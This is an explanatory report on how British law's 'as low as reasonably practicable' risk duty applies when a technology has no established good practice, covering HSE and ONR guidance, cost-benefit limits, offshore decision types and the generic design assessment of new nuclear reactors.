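# Showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable when a technology has no established good practice

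## What the law asks and what good practice does for it

British law requires anyone whose work puts people at risk to keep that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company that runs a chemical plant, a building site or a power station must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Most companies never have to make that comparison, because following good practice is usually enough. Good practice means the standards, codes and methods that the regulator recognises as meeting the law for a given hazard.

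The shortcut depends on others having done much the same thing before. British regulators have had to consider new reactor designs, pipelines that carry carbon dioxide to underground storage, and gas networks converted to hydrogen when there was little or no good practice to follow, so the developers had to offer other evidence. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) also have to argue that systems nobody has run before are safe.

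### The duty and the test

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* requires every employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the duty to people outside the workforce, such as the neighbours of a plant. Anyone who has the duty is called a dutyholder. Risk specialists say ALARP instead of the Act's phrase, and *ALARP "at a glance"*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the two as interchangeable outside formal legal documents. The courts read "risk" in section 3 as the possibility of danger, so a clean accident record alone does not discharge the duty. However, HSE expects dutyholders to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, because a list of every conceivable hazard in a workplace would be too long to be useful.

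The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about whether a mine owner should have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. The dutyholder, here the mine owner, must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The presumption is that the dutyholder will adopt the safety measure unless they can show why they should not. HSE warns its own staff that some harm will still happen where risks are ALARP, and calls this "an uncomfortable thought for many people".

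A dutyholder may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. It can therefore have to pay for a measure even when the cost is well above the benefit, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure as soon as the cost exceeded the benefit. In HSE's examples of the extremes, £1 million is plainly too much to spend on saving five people from bruised knees but plainly justified to prevent an explosion that could kill 150. HSE offers no formula for the cases in between, but it holds that the greater the risk, the greater the disproportion must be before a dutyholder can refuse. It also holds that the dutyholder's ability to afford the measure is irrelevant.

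HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn circular for inspectors of hazardous installations, came closer to giving a number. Inspectors were to divide a measure's cost per death prevented by the value of preventing one death, then about £1 million. A company could refuse the measure only if this ratio was above 1, or possibly 2, for risks that were already very low, and at least 10 for risks at the edge of what HSE would permit. Suppose a £3 million valve would prevent, on average, half a death over the life of a plant. That is £6 million per death prevented, a ratio of 6. The company would have to fit the valve if the plant's risk was near the limit, but could probably decline if the risk was already very low.

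### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions, using a framework it first drew up for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended to all industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE would rule out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits, unless the dutyholder can reduce it. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that further measures are likely to fail the test of gross disproportion. Risks between these two regions are tolerable if ALARP. "Tolerable" means that society is willing to live with the risk for the sake of some benefit, provided that someone is controlling it properly, though many individuals might decline to take it.

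Each boundary is a person's annual chance of death. Risktec, a risk consultancy, lists the boundaries in a table and traces the upper limit for workers to HSE, which chose it because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups of workers already faced.

| Region | Worker, chance of death per year | Member of the public, chance of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
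| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

HSE puts the average British worker's chance of a fatal accident at work at less than 1 in 100,000 a year, so the upper limit for workers is at least a hundred times the average.

These numbers are easy to misapply. As Nicholls points out, they are ceilings for all the hazards a person faces from an activity taken together, so an engineer who studies a single accident scenario has to work to a smaller share of them. They also cover only the risk to one person, whereas HSE regards a single accident that kills ten people as worse than ten accidents that kill one each, and expects the judgement of gross disproportion to reflect that. For a reactor or a long pipeline, the risk to each individual can seem acceptably low while the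 worst accident remains a concern. HSE also expects controls to meet good practice as a minimum, however low the estimated risk.

Both the test and the regions are under revision for the nuclear industry. In *Quantum v Baker* (2011), a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the Act, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. In November 2025, a government-commissioned taskforce proposed replacing the test with plain proportionality. Ministers chose a milder change. They will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and intend to finish by the end of 2026, according to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026).

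Ministers also complained that the industry reads the regions too cautiously. Their example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when people in the UK receive an average of 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. An expert panel was to clarify the terms by June 2026, and the old test applies until the new wording arrives. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

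### Who regulates, and what they read

HSE enforces the 1974 Act in most of industry, and local authorities enforce it in places such as shops, offices and restaurants. HSE also used to license nuclear power stations, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does this. ONR's statutory purposes include the safety of workers on nuclear sites and of anyone else the work there might harm. The Environment Agency protects the environment in England, which on nuclear sites mainly means regulating radioactive waste and discharges.

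The Environment Agency also applies a different test, the "best available techniques". According to the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles agreed by ministries, regulators and the nuclear industry, wider social and economic factors can be considered when judging compliance with this test. The ALARP test covers only the risk and sacrifice that belong to the dutyholder's own business, so a developer cannot meet the ALARP duty by citing a new technology's benefits to the climate or the economy.

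For a new reactor design, ONR judges the safety of people and the Environment Agency judges the effect on the environment. HSE is the safety regulator for carbon dioxide pipelines and gas networks converted to hydrogen. On sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, HSE and the Environment Agency act jointly, and HSE normally leads where human safety is at issue, according to the UK government's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences* (2026).

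In the more hazardous industries, the dutyholder has to submit a safety case to the regulator rather than wait for an inspection to establish whether risks are ALARP. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, the dutyholder identifies the hazards, explains what prevents each from causing an accident and what limits the damage if one happens, and argues that no further measures are reasonably practicable. If HSE finds at the design stage that the chosen option does not reduce risks ALARP, it can reject the case, ask for a different design or stop the work. Ministers now say that nuclear safety cases have grown far too detailed, and want short documents that the operators themselves understand, in place of long ones that consultants write for the regulator's benefit. The complaint may be fair, but the length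 of a safety case depends partly on how much of the argument its writers have to develop themselves because they cannot take it from good practice.

### What good practice does

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law, when a dutyholder applies them appropriately to a relevant case. The recognition is what counts. A habit that every company in an industry shares may still fall short of the law, and a few companies with unusually high standards do not thereby raise the minimum for everybody else. (HSE keeps "best practice" as a separate term for what goes beyond the legal minimum.)

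Most good practice is written down in approved codes of practice, HSE guidance, British and international standards, and guidance from trade bodies. The approved codes have a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow the relevant part of one, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A company that followed the code has done enough to comply with the law on the points the code covers. The other sources do not have this status. In its recent policy on the subject, summarised alongside Wangmo's article, ONR stresses that relevant good practice is a concept regulators use and that the law does not prescribe it.

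Before HSE recognises a practice, it must be satisfied that the practice takes account, where relevant, of the risk to individuals, accidents that kill many people at once, costs and benefits, and technical feasibility. It prefers measures that remove a hazard or contain it by engineering to those that rely on procedures or protective clothing. It also wants a clear statement of the circumstances to which the practice applies. The weighing that *Edwards* requires has therefore been done once for everyone who later uses the practice. This is why HSE can say that adopting the practice relieves a dutyholder of the need, "but not the legal duty", to take explicit account of individual risk, cost, technical feasibility and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

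Suppose a small workshop buys an ordinary pillar drill. The spindle can catch a sleeve or a lock of hair. A recognised standard covers guards for machines of this kind, so the owner checks that the standard fits this drill and this use of it, installs the guard, shows the operator how to work with it and keeps it in repair. On paper the demonstration might run to half a page. (Regulations on work equipment set a stricter test than ALARP for dangerous moving parts, but the general duty covers the drill too, and inspectors use good practice to judge both.)

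The owner does not have to estimate how many times a year an unguarded spindle would catch somebody, or put a monetary value on a hand injury. The owner also does not have to work out how much output the workshop loses because the guard slows the drill down, although HSE would count that loss as part of the cost. An owner who would rather fit a light sensor than the standard guard has to do some of this work, because HSE wants proof that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. Even then, the owner can use the standard guard as a definite point of comparison.

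*Ways of Working* applies the same logic to nuclear sites. If there is definitive and relevant good practice for a hazard, the dutyholder can rely on it without commissioning new studies from first principles, and may even copy a whole facility.

### What goes missing

Without a standard, the first thing the owner of the drill would lack is evidence from other people's accidents. A standard for guards rests on a long record of injuries to people operating unguarded machines. A company without that kind of record has to estimate how often things will go wrong, and HSE's withdrawn circular put the uncertainty in such estimates at a factor of ten or more. For the £3 million valve, if accidents are ten times likelier than the company thinks, the ratio of cost to benefit falls from 6 to 0.6 and the company has to fit the valve on any plant. If they are ten times rarer, the ratio rises to 60 and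 hardly any regulator would insist. With that much uncertainty, even a correct calculation can't settle whether the company must fit the valve. HSE adds that the uncertainty is generally worst for events that are unlikely but very harmful, which are the events that matter most for a reactor or a high-pressure pipeline.

Without established good practice, there is also no agreed list of measures. A standard lets the company and the inspector check the same guard against the same drawing. When there is no standard, they have to agree on which measures deserve consideration, and it is hard to say when that discussion should stop. HSE is clear that ALARP does not require every precaution someone could think of. The withdrawn circular allowed the discussion to end once neither the operator nor HSE could identify a further measure that looked reasonable at first sight. That seems a sensible place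 to stop for a familiar type of plant, but for a new one, a short list may only mean that neither side knows the technology well enough to think of the right precaution.

A company surely knows what its own valve would cost, but it has no settled view of how much is too much. HSE suggests judging gross disproportion by what companies in comparable circumstances have had to spend, and a first-of-a-kind project may have nothing comparable. The baseline is uncertain too. When a company improves an existing plant, it measures each option against the plant as it stands. For something not yet built, HSE wants the comparison to start from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, and its example is existing good practice.

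Even a new technology usually has established good practice for some of its risks. Workers who convert a gas network to hydrogen, for example, still dig trenches and climb ladders, and there is ample good practice for both. HSE expects good practice to be patchy for big investments and for industries that work under safety cases, and it says to follow good practice there as far as it goes and argue the rest from first principles.

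## What regulators say to do when good practice is missing

According to *Expert guidance on risk management*, HSE wrote much of its ALARP guidance for unusual work with no established good practice, and for places such as nuclear and petrochemical plants where a disaster is possible. HSE has since withdrawn its circular for inspectors of hazardous installations and moved *Reducing risks, protecting people* to the National Archive. In June 2025 HSE said that it was turning the framework of three risk regions into web pages and did not intend to change its principles. The older documents are therefore still the fullest record of how HSE reasons about novelty, though ONR's guides are more up to date.

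### Uncertainty and ignorance

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* distinguishes uncertainty, where people know which factors matter but can't say precisely how likely the harm is or how bad it would be, from ignorance, where an important factor has not occurred to them. A calculation can't account for a hazard that nobody included in it, so HSE addresses ignorance by consulting people from many disciplines and publishing its thinking early, while others can still challenge it.

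Uncertainty is easier to deal with when it comes from sparse data than when it comes from doubt about the model itself. If the data are sparse, an analyst can put confidence limits on an estimate and run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. More research may then narrow the range. HSE's example of doubt about the model is a crack growing in the wall of a pressure vessel, where engineers can disagree about how the growth depends on the material and on past stresses. HSE relies on peer review and rival hypotheses in such cases. Where nobody can test the hypotheses, it uses expert judgement, and confidence then depends on how it chose the experts and dealt with their biases. Some systems are also so sensitive to their starting conditions that better data improve the prediction only up to a point.

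HSE invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence is too uncertain for anyone to evaluate the possible outcomes well enough to continue the risk assessment. Good reason could be a close resemblance to an activity known to be dangerous, or a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm could occur. Here too, a clean accident record is not enough to dismiss the concern, though HSE gives some weight to a thorough search for a risk that repeatedly finds nothing.

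When evidence is missing, HSE takes a precautionary approach by assuming a credible scenario, which ranges from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one depending on how much is unknown. If toxicologists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, HSE can assume that it does and require strict controls. This approach seldom means a ban. The assessment is narrower than a full one, and a badly chosen scenario would make it unreliable.

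### What an inspector should accept

For a new plant, inspectors can use HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which covers design. They check the proposal against whatever agreed good practice exists and against general principles, such as removing a hazard rather than controlling it. Such a principle can sometimes decide a case without an estimate of how often accidents happen. For example, HSE said it would not license in Britain the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in which cooling water that turned to steam could speed up the nuclear reaction, producing more heat and more steam.

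HSE also expects a new facility to create no more risk than the best existing practice for comparable functions. The designer should start with the safest practicable option and move to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. Even if a plant is made entirely of proven components, HSE wants an explicit assessment of the risks of the whole plant, because combining components can create risks that no component standard covers.

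The withdrawn circular went further. When uncertainty was large or the worst accident could kill many people, HSE expected a company to adopt any measure that looked reasonable at first sight. HSE also told inspectors to invoke the precautionary principle if the evidence was too uncertain for a cost-benefit comparison to rule out a measure with confidence. This threshold is lower than the one in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, where the principle applies only when the risk assessment itself can't continue. Under the circular, a company could finish its assessment, find that a measure cost too much, and still have to install it because its figures were too uncertain to justify refusing.

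ONR gives its inspectors similar advice in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. It reduces the ALARP test to two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so? When no standard sets out what more could be done, the dutyholder has to show that it looked for further measures itself, so ONR expects a more rigorous study of the options. The study should cover partial measures, combinations of measures, and the time each would take. A simple measure available soon may be worth having while engineers build a better one.

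In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), ONR also asks for a safety case to rest on independent and diverse arguments, so that it does not depend too heavily on any one of them. ONR normally expects dutyholders to use conservative data, meaning data that err on the side of safety, but it recognises that best estimates can sometimes give a safer result. If an analyst assumes the worst at every step of a severe accident, the calculation may suggest that further protection would make no difference, and the company will not install a measure that might have worked. Even when best estimates are used, ONR wants a search for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in an assumption makes the consequences very much worse.

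### The offshore industry's three types of decision

Offshore oil and gas operators have their own method, which their trade body, Oil & Gas UK, set out in *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014). The guidance is voluntary and is meant for the companies that make the decisions. An operator first classes a decision as type A, B or C, which are points on a continuous scale, and the type indicates how much evidence the decision needs.

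| Type | Activity | Knowledge of the risk | What usually settles the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing new or unusual | Well understood, with established data and methods | Good practice |
| B | New to the company or the area, or infrequent | Some uncertainty | Good practice and an engineering risk assessment |
| C | An unproven design, a prototype or a first use | Significant uncertainty, unproven data or methods, or experts who disagree | Any relevant good practice, a detailed risk assessment and a precautionary approach |

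For a type C decision, the operator replaces uncertain analysis with conservative assumptions, which makes a safety measure more likely to pass the test. The operator must consider at least the worst accident that could really happen, but may leave out hypothetical hazards for which there is no evidence. Oil & Gas UK accepts that an operator may end up paying for a measure whose cost looks grossly disproportionate, because the operator could not show with sufficient certainty that the risk would be ALARP without it.

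One of its worked examples concerns an old platform, where the difficulty is uncertainty rather than novelty. A corroding caisson (a long vertical pipe) hung in the sea directly above the platform's gas export pipeline. The operator had no inspection data for the parts that worried it most. Two of its twelve caissons had failed in 20 years, which implies a failure rate of about 1 in 120 per caisson per year, or about 1 in 18 if failures had become possible only in the last three years. A dropped-object calculation gave a 17% chance that the falling caisson would hit the pipeline. But that method assumes an object may enter the water at any angle, and the caisson was already in the water and pointing at the pipeline, so the upper estimate was 100%. Nobody could test the undersea valve meant to cut off the gas. If the valve failed, the chance that the gas would ignite was between 10% and 100%.

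Multiplying these ranges gives a yearly probability of between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 18 for a catastrophic fire with a failed valve. The risk to individual workers was very probably intolerable, so the operator did not need to narrow that range before shutting the platform down. To restart, it planned to inspect the caisson, fit a restraint to hold it if it broke, check the valve and eventually remove the caisson.

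Oil & Gas UK differs from the regulators on public opinion. It lets an operator move a decision towards type C if pressure groups are likely to object or the national press may take an interest. ONR decides whether the risk is ALARP without considering such matters, and only then considers wider factors within its authority, such as relevant government policy or the effect on risk at another company's site. The offshore approach more openly reflects how companies make controversial decisions, but ONR's is easier to defend in court because press attention does not change how practicable a measure is.

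### Why a cost-benefit analysis cannot carry the case

A developer with no standard to follow may be tempted to base the decision on a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a plant will run for 30 years, and a £5 million safety measure would eliminate an accident that would kill 50 people. If preventing each death is worth £2 million, the accident would do £100 million of harm. (HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, in 2025 prices.) Assume that the developer may refuse the measure only if its cost is more than ten times its benefit, which is a disproportion factor of ten. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* treats a higher factor as unlikely.

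If future benefits are not discounted, the most the company must spend is the accident's yearly probability multiplied by 30 years, £100 million and ten.

| Yearly probability of the accident | Expected benefit over 30 years | Most the company must spend | Result for a £5 million measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £3 million | £30 million | Install it |
| 1 in 10,000 | £0.3 million | £3 million | Refuse it |
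| 1 in 100,000 | £0.03 million | £0.3 million | Refuse it |

Using HSE's current value of a life would raise the three limits to about £34 million, £3.4 million and £0.34 million, but would not change any of the results. The result depends on the accident's frequency and switches at a probability of about 1 in 6,000 a year. Experience alone would rarely show whether a new technology is above or below that. To be 95% confident that the accident is rarer than 1 in 6,000 a year, an operator would need about 18,000 years of plant operation without one.

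The uncertainty may be greater than the table shows, because the disproportion factor shrinks as the risk falls. According to ONR, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public when he spoke at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. That factor would cut the limit in the bottom row from £300,000 to £60,000. A hundredfold uncertainty about the frequency would then make the amount the company must spend uncertain by a factor of five hundred.

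The refusal in the middle row is not secure either. The £5 million cost is only 1.7 times the £3 million limit. HSE notes that some inputs to these analyses may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. It does not find a refusal compelling if the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, unless the company has already used the extreme value. Under the withdrawn circular, an inspector could have invoked the precautionary principle and required the measure.

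HSE gives a similar calculation in its checklist, for a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE assumes that somebody has already estimated the frequency of the explosion, at 1 in 100,000 a year, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 over 25 years to eliminate the risk. If the frequency were ten times higher, the sum would be £930,000. HSE offers the method only for coarse screening, which seems the right use.

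HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis alone does not make an ALARP case and cannot justify an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering. ONR likewise allows it only in support of qualitative arguments. Even a perfect estimate of frequency would not remove the need for other evidence, because the analysis covers only measures and accidents that people have already thought of.

### Six kinds of fallback evidence

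In this report, "fallback evidence" means whatever is used in place of missing good practice. The term and the grouping that follows are the report's own, and no regulator uses them.

- *Read-across* means applying good practice or data from a similar technology. The developer has to argue that the differences do not matter or that it has allowed for them.
- *Analysis and tests from first principles* use physics, engineering and experiments to work out how the technology behaves and how it fails. They need no operating record, but the models and tests must represent the conditions that the real system will meet.
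- *Comparison with the technology replaced* measures the new risk against the risk from whatever does the same job now. The developer needs sound data on the old technology as well as the new one.
- *Conservative margins and layers of protection* make a system strong enough for worse conditions than anyone expects, and add barriers so that one failure does not cause an accident. They make the case less dependent on accurate predictions.
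- *Staged exposure with hold points* begins with few people or a small quantity of the hazard and expands as evidence comes in. A hold point is a stage that the project may not pass until a reviewer has accepted stated evidence.
- *Independent confirmation* comes from people who did not produce the original evidence and who check it, repeat it or try to refute it. It is worth little unless they have enough access and expertise to find a serious mistake.

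Read-across and comparison are easy to confuse because both involve an older technology. Designing a hydrogen pipe to a natural gas standard is read-across, while calculating the expected deaths from each gas and comparing the figures is comparison. A comparison can show that a change makes nobody less safe, but it can't establish ALARP on its own. The new technology may be no more dangerous than the old and still lack a cheap safety measure that the law requires.

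British regulators accept all six kinds. HSE will consider good practice from comparable circumstances if it applies directly or after suitable modification. ONR asks for first-principles analysis, conservative assumptions and, where reasonably practicable, research to reduce uncertainty. HSE's rule that a new plant should be no riskier than the best existing practice is a form of comparison, and both regulators consult outside experts. There is least general guidance on staged exposure. ONR grants permission for a new nuclear facility at key stages of the project, after considering the safety case and its own inspections. This stops a developer from going too far on weak evidence, but a stage provides new information only if someone has planned what to measure during it.

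The kinds of evidence are most useful in combination, provided that they are independent. The operator of the platform with the corroding caisson assumed that the inspection and the restraint each had a 10% chance of failing, treated them as independent, and concluded that together they would cut the risk a hundredfold. If a misunderstanding about the corrosion had led the inspectors to pass a weak caisson and the engineers to attach the restraint to weak steel, the reduction could have been closer to tenfold. Similarly, a computer model and a laboratory test don't confirm each other if the analysts adjusted the model to fit that test. Oil & Gas UK also warns against averaging the results when methods disagree. The operator should go back to the data and assumptions, and take the precautionary approach if significant doubt remains.

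### The Catch-22 objection

The law does not make established good practice a condition of a licence. If it did, no first-of-a-kind plant could open, and developers could rightly complain that the regulator wants to see a precedent that nobody can set without a licence.

The law does not require this, and ONR lets dutyholders take another approach if it reduces risks ALARP. The developer can do much of the necessary work before it gets a licence, by testing components, using data from related industries, building in wide margins and paying outsiders to look for errors. If a serious accident is still plausible after this work and its likelihood is unknown, the regulator may be right to refuse a licence.

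The objection is partly justified as a complaint about cost. The first developer pays for the tests and the options studies. Developers who later copy its reactor can generally avoid revisiting the old ALARP arguments if the overall risk is low and they make a suitable case to ONR. The first developer also has to persuade inspectors who, without a precedent, must use their discretion to decide how much evidence is enough. Critics of nuclear regulation blame this kind of discretion for delay and excessive caution.

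Some evidence comes only from use. Laboratory tests can speed up the ageing of a material but may miss what 30 years of service does to it, and trained technicians do not treat a gas boiler the way a household does. A limited permission can get around this problem, because a small trial produces the record needed to decide on a larger one. This works best for faults common enough to appear in a small trial. An accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 per site would probably not happen in a ten-site trial even if the trial lasted a century.

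## How a new reactor design is judged before it is built

A trial run can't show how rare severe accidents will be, so British regulators examine a new type of reactor on paper before it is built, in a staged review called generic design assessment (GDA). The review is "generic" because it covers a design that could be built on several sites and leaves the details of any one site for later. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) carries out the review alongside the Environment Agency, and its part covers security as well as safety.

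GDA grew out of the government's 2006 energy review, and the first assessments began a year later, according to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024). The motive was partly commercial, because changing a drawing costs far less than changing a half-built plant, and investors want to hear about serious objections before they commit their money. GDA is voluntary, so a company may apply for a site licence with a design that has not been through it, though ONR expects most designs to go through it first.

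### Who applies and what they submit

The applicant is usually the company that sells the reactor, sometimes in a consortium. It applies to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and if the application fits government policy, a minister asks the two regulators to begin. The regulators still decide for themselves whether to start and whether to continue. The applicant pays ONR's costs, and ONR warns that the applicant's own costs will be much higher.

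ONR will assess a whole plant or a major portion of one, but not a novel safety system by itself, because it can't judge the system without knowing what plant the system has to protect. ONR is also wary of assessing designs so unfinished that its inspectors would end up helping to design them.

The review has up to three steps. ONR's indicative timetable allows 12 months for each of the first two and 24 months for the third.

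In Step 1, the applicant and the regulators agree the scope and programme. The applicant describes the design, its hazards and the main safety claims, and explains how it intends to demonstrate ALARP. It lists the codes and standards it used, including any the design does not meet. It also defines an imaginary site with an assumed population, earthquake hazard and weather. These assumptions should be demanding enough to cover the real sites where the reactor might be built.

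The applicant then compares its documents with what British regulators expect and proposes how to fill the gaps. Documents for foreign designs tend to have gaps in the ALARP argument. British law mostly sets goals, whereas a safety document written for a country with prescriptive rules may show that the design complies with them but not whether anything more was reasonably practicable.

Step 2 is a search for any fundamental problem that could rule the design out. The applicant submits a schedule of possible faults and the protection against each, along with its safety analyses and its checks on the computer codes used in them. It must show that the design is likely to reduce risks ALARP and that its methods and standards match relevant good practice, and it must justify any that don't. For a novel design, this step is the first serious test of the evidence used where there is no established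 good practice.

In Step 3, ONR examines the evidence behind the claims, normally in 22 technical topics, from structural integrity to human factors. It reads the main claims broadly and then samples the detail, mainly where a weakness would be most dangerous. It may also commission its own calculations or research. Sampling can reveal that a safety case is generally weak, but it can miss an isolated mistake in a document inspectors did not read.

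Between steps, ONR holds a readiness review, and the applicant can't proceed until the work on every topic is satisfactory. These hold points add no operating experience, because nobody operates a reactor between them. ONR also expects the applicant to have finished adequate research before GDA begins, which is demanding for a first-of-a-kind design.

An applicant can save time if an established foreign regulator has already assessed the design. ONR thinks this could cut the timetable by up to half for a mature design, although it must still reach its own judgement. It thinks much less time can be saved where the technology is novel and the evidence isn't ready at the start.

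### Freezing the design

During Step 2, the applicant freezes the design at an agreed date, called the design reference point, so that the safety case and the drawings describe the same plant. One list includes every document that defines the plant as of that date, and the safety case must match those documents exactly. A second list tracks the latest version of everything the applicant has submitted.

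The applicant may still change the design, and sometimes must do so to answer the regulators. It must grade each change by its possible effect on safety and security and tell ONR about the more significant ones. For example, moving a tank of cooling water to a higher floor could alter the analyses of earthquake effects on the building, flooding in the rooms below and faults in the reactor. Late in Step 3, a change like this could undo months of assessment, so ONR must agree to it before it becomes part of the design under review.

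### Questions, blocking issues and findings

The regulators grade their questions by seriousness. A regulatory query asks for clarification and does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that needs new work. A regulatory issue is a serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance. If the applicant answers a query badly, the regulators can turn it into an observation or an issue.

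The applicant must answer each observation or issue with a plan that sets out the work and how long it will take. Rolls-Royce SMR (2026), for example, wrote a plan on "component diversity", which means using different kinds of parts so that one flaw does not disable every layer of protection. Mechanical engineering was the lead topic, but the plan also involved electrical engineering, control systems, fault studies and probabilistic safety analysis.

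If significant problems remain at the end of Step 3 but look solvable, ONR can issue an interim acceptance that lists them as "GDA issues". The applicant must have a credible plan for resolving each one. ONR will not consider allowing construction that affects nuclear safety until every issue is resolved. If ONR finds an unacceptable shortfall, it issues no acceptance.

ONR records an assessment finding when the generic case is sufficient but some further evidence can only come later. That evidence may depend on the site, the operator's choices, the manufacturer's detailed design or tests during construction. The finding does not block acceptance, but the future site licensee has to deal with it.

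If the calculations do not show that an emergency cooling pump of the proposed capacity would keep the fuel cool, the design itself may be wrong, and ONR would have reason to raise a GDA issue. If the calculations are sound but nobody has chosen a manufacturer, ONR can leave tests of the actual pump until later as an assessment finding. This division is sensible for familiar equipment but riskier for an unprecedented component, because the licensee may get a bad test result after constructing the building around it.

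### What acceptance permits

A successful three-step assessment ends with a Design Acceptance Confirmation from ONR and a Statement of Design Acceptability from the Environment Agency. ONR's confirmation means it is confident that a company could build and operate the design safely and securely on a site within the assumed limits. The agency's statement means it has found no GDA issues and considers the design capable of meeting environmental requirements, as it explains in *GDA Step 1 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*. The agency consults the public before it decides.

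Neither document permits anyone to build a reactor, and ONR says that no output of GDA is legally binding. The developer still needs a nuclear site licence, and acceptance of the design does not guarantee one. Even with a licence, the developer needs ONR's specific permission to begin construction that affects nuclear safety. Acceptance helps the developer because ONR will not repeat its assessment unless something changes. Acceptance lasts ten years. To renew it, the applicant may have to improve the design if new safety measures have become reasonably practicable.

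A new reactor technology also needs "regulatory justification", a ministerial decision that its social and economic benefits outweigh any harm to health from radiation. Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification* describes this as a legal requirement separate from site licences and environmental permits. Although ministers can consider those benefits, a developer can't use them to satisfy the ALARP duty.

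ONR does not use ALARP to judge protection against sabotage and theft. The government defines the threat, which comes from an intelligent adversary, and ONR holds that nobody can estimate such a risk numerically the way they can for many accidents.

### The designs so far

ONR and the Environment Agency began Generic Design Assessment (GDA) in 2007 with four designs, two of which the vendors withdrew part-way through. In total, four designs have now completed the full process. ONR gives full acceptance only when the applicant has resolved every GDA issue, so these designs finished with none outstanding.

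| Design and applicant | Dates | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR (EDF and AREVA) | 2007 to 2012 | About 5 years | Accepted, no blocking issues left |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2007 to 2017 | About 10 years, including a pause of several years | Accepted, no blocking issues left |
| UK ABWR (Hitachi-GE) | 2013 to 2017 | About 4 years | Accepted, no blocking issues left |
| UK HPR1000 (CGN, EDF and GNI) | 2017 to 2022 | About 5 years | Accepted, no blocking issues left |
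| Rolls-Royce SMR | From April 2022, with completion planned for December 2026 | 57 months planned | In Step 3 since July 2024 |
| BWRX-300 (GE Vernova Hitachi) | January 2024 to December 2025 | About 23 months | Statement after two steps |
| SMR-300 (Holtec) | Ended March 2026 | Two steps | Statement after two steps, 14 areas needing more work |
| Xe-100 (X-energy) | Government request in September 2026 | | No result yet |

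The AP1000 assessment looks slower than it was because it was paused, but a long pause can also create work. The vendor keeps developing the design and good practice changes in the meantime, so ONR may have to reassess parts it had finished.

The Rolls-Royce SMR is a small modular reactor, a plant smaller than the usual power station and designed around factory-built modules. In its Step 2 report, ONR expected the whole assessment to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. World Nuclear News' *Rolls-Royce SMR progresses to final step of UK assessment* gave an earlier target of August 2026. The company was still in the third step when it announced its regulatory justification in 2026. At Step 2, ONR found no fundamental safety shortfall, but in *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* it made that judgement subject to evidence the company had yet to supply.

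GE Vernova Hitachi and Holtec stopped after two steps, which is quicker but only defers the detailed examination. If a developer takes either design to a particular site, ONR will do the equivalent of Step 3, and the licensee will have to resolve any outstanding observations and issues before construction. *Advanced Reactor Hits Key Milestone in Former Coal Plant Transformation*, published by Tomorrow's World Today, reports that Holtec's reactor needs more work in 14 areas but that the regulators found no fundamental shortfalls in 21 technical topics.

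The Xe-100 differs more from the earlier designs because it is a high-temperature reactor cooled by gas, whereas all the others in the table use water. The government asked the regulators to begin assessing it in September 2026 (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). In December, ministers endorsed a plan to build up to 12 of them at Hartlepool (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Next generation nuclear project endorsed*, 2026). ONR can still reject the design, but a public endorsement this early makes a refusal more awkward.

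### The complaint about delay and over-design

The UK government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in early 2025 under John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading. In its final report that November, summarised in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the taskforce made 47 recommendations and blamed "fragmented and duplicative oversight" for paralysing projects. The government accepted all 47 in March 2026. It agreed that a culture of risk aversion had led to disproportionate use of ALARP, and that nobody had the power to settle disagreements between regulators.

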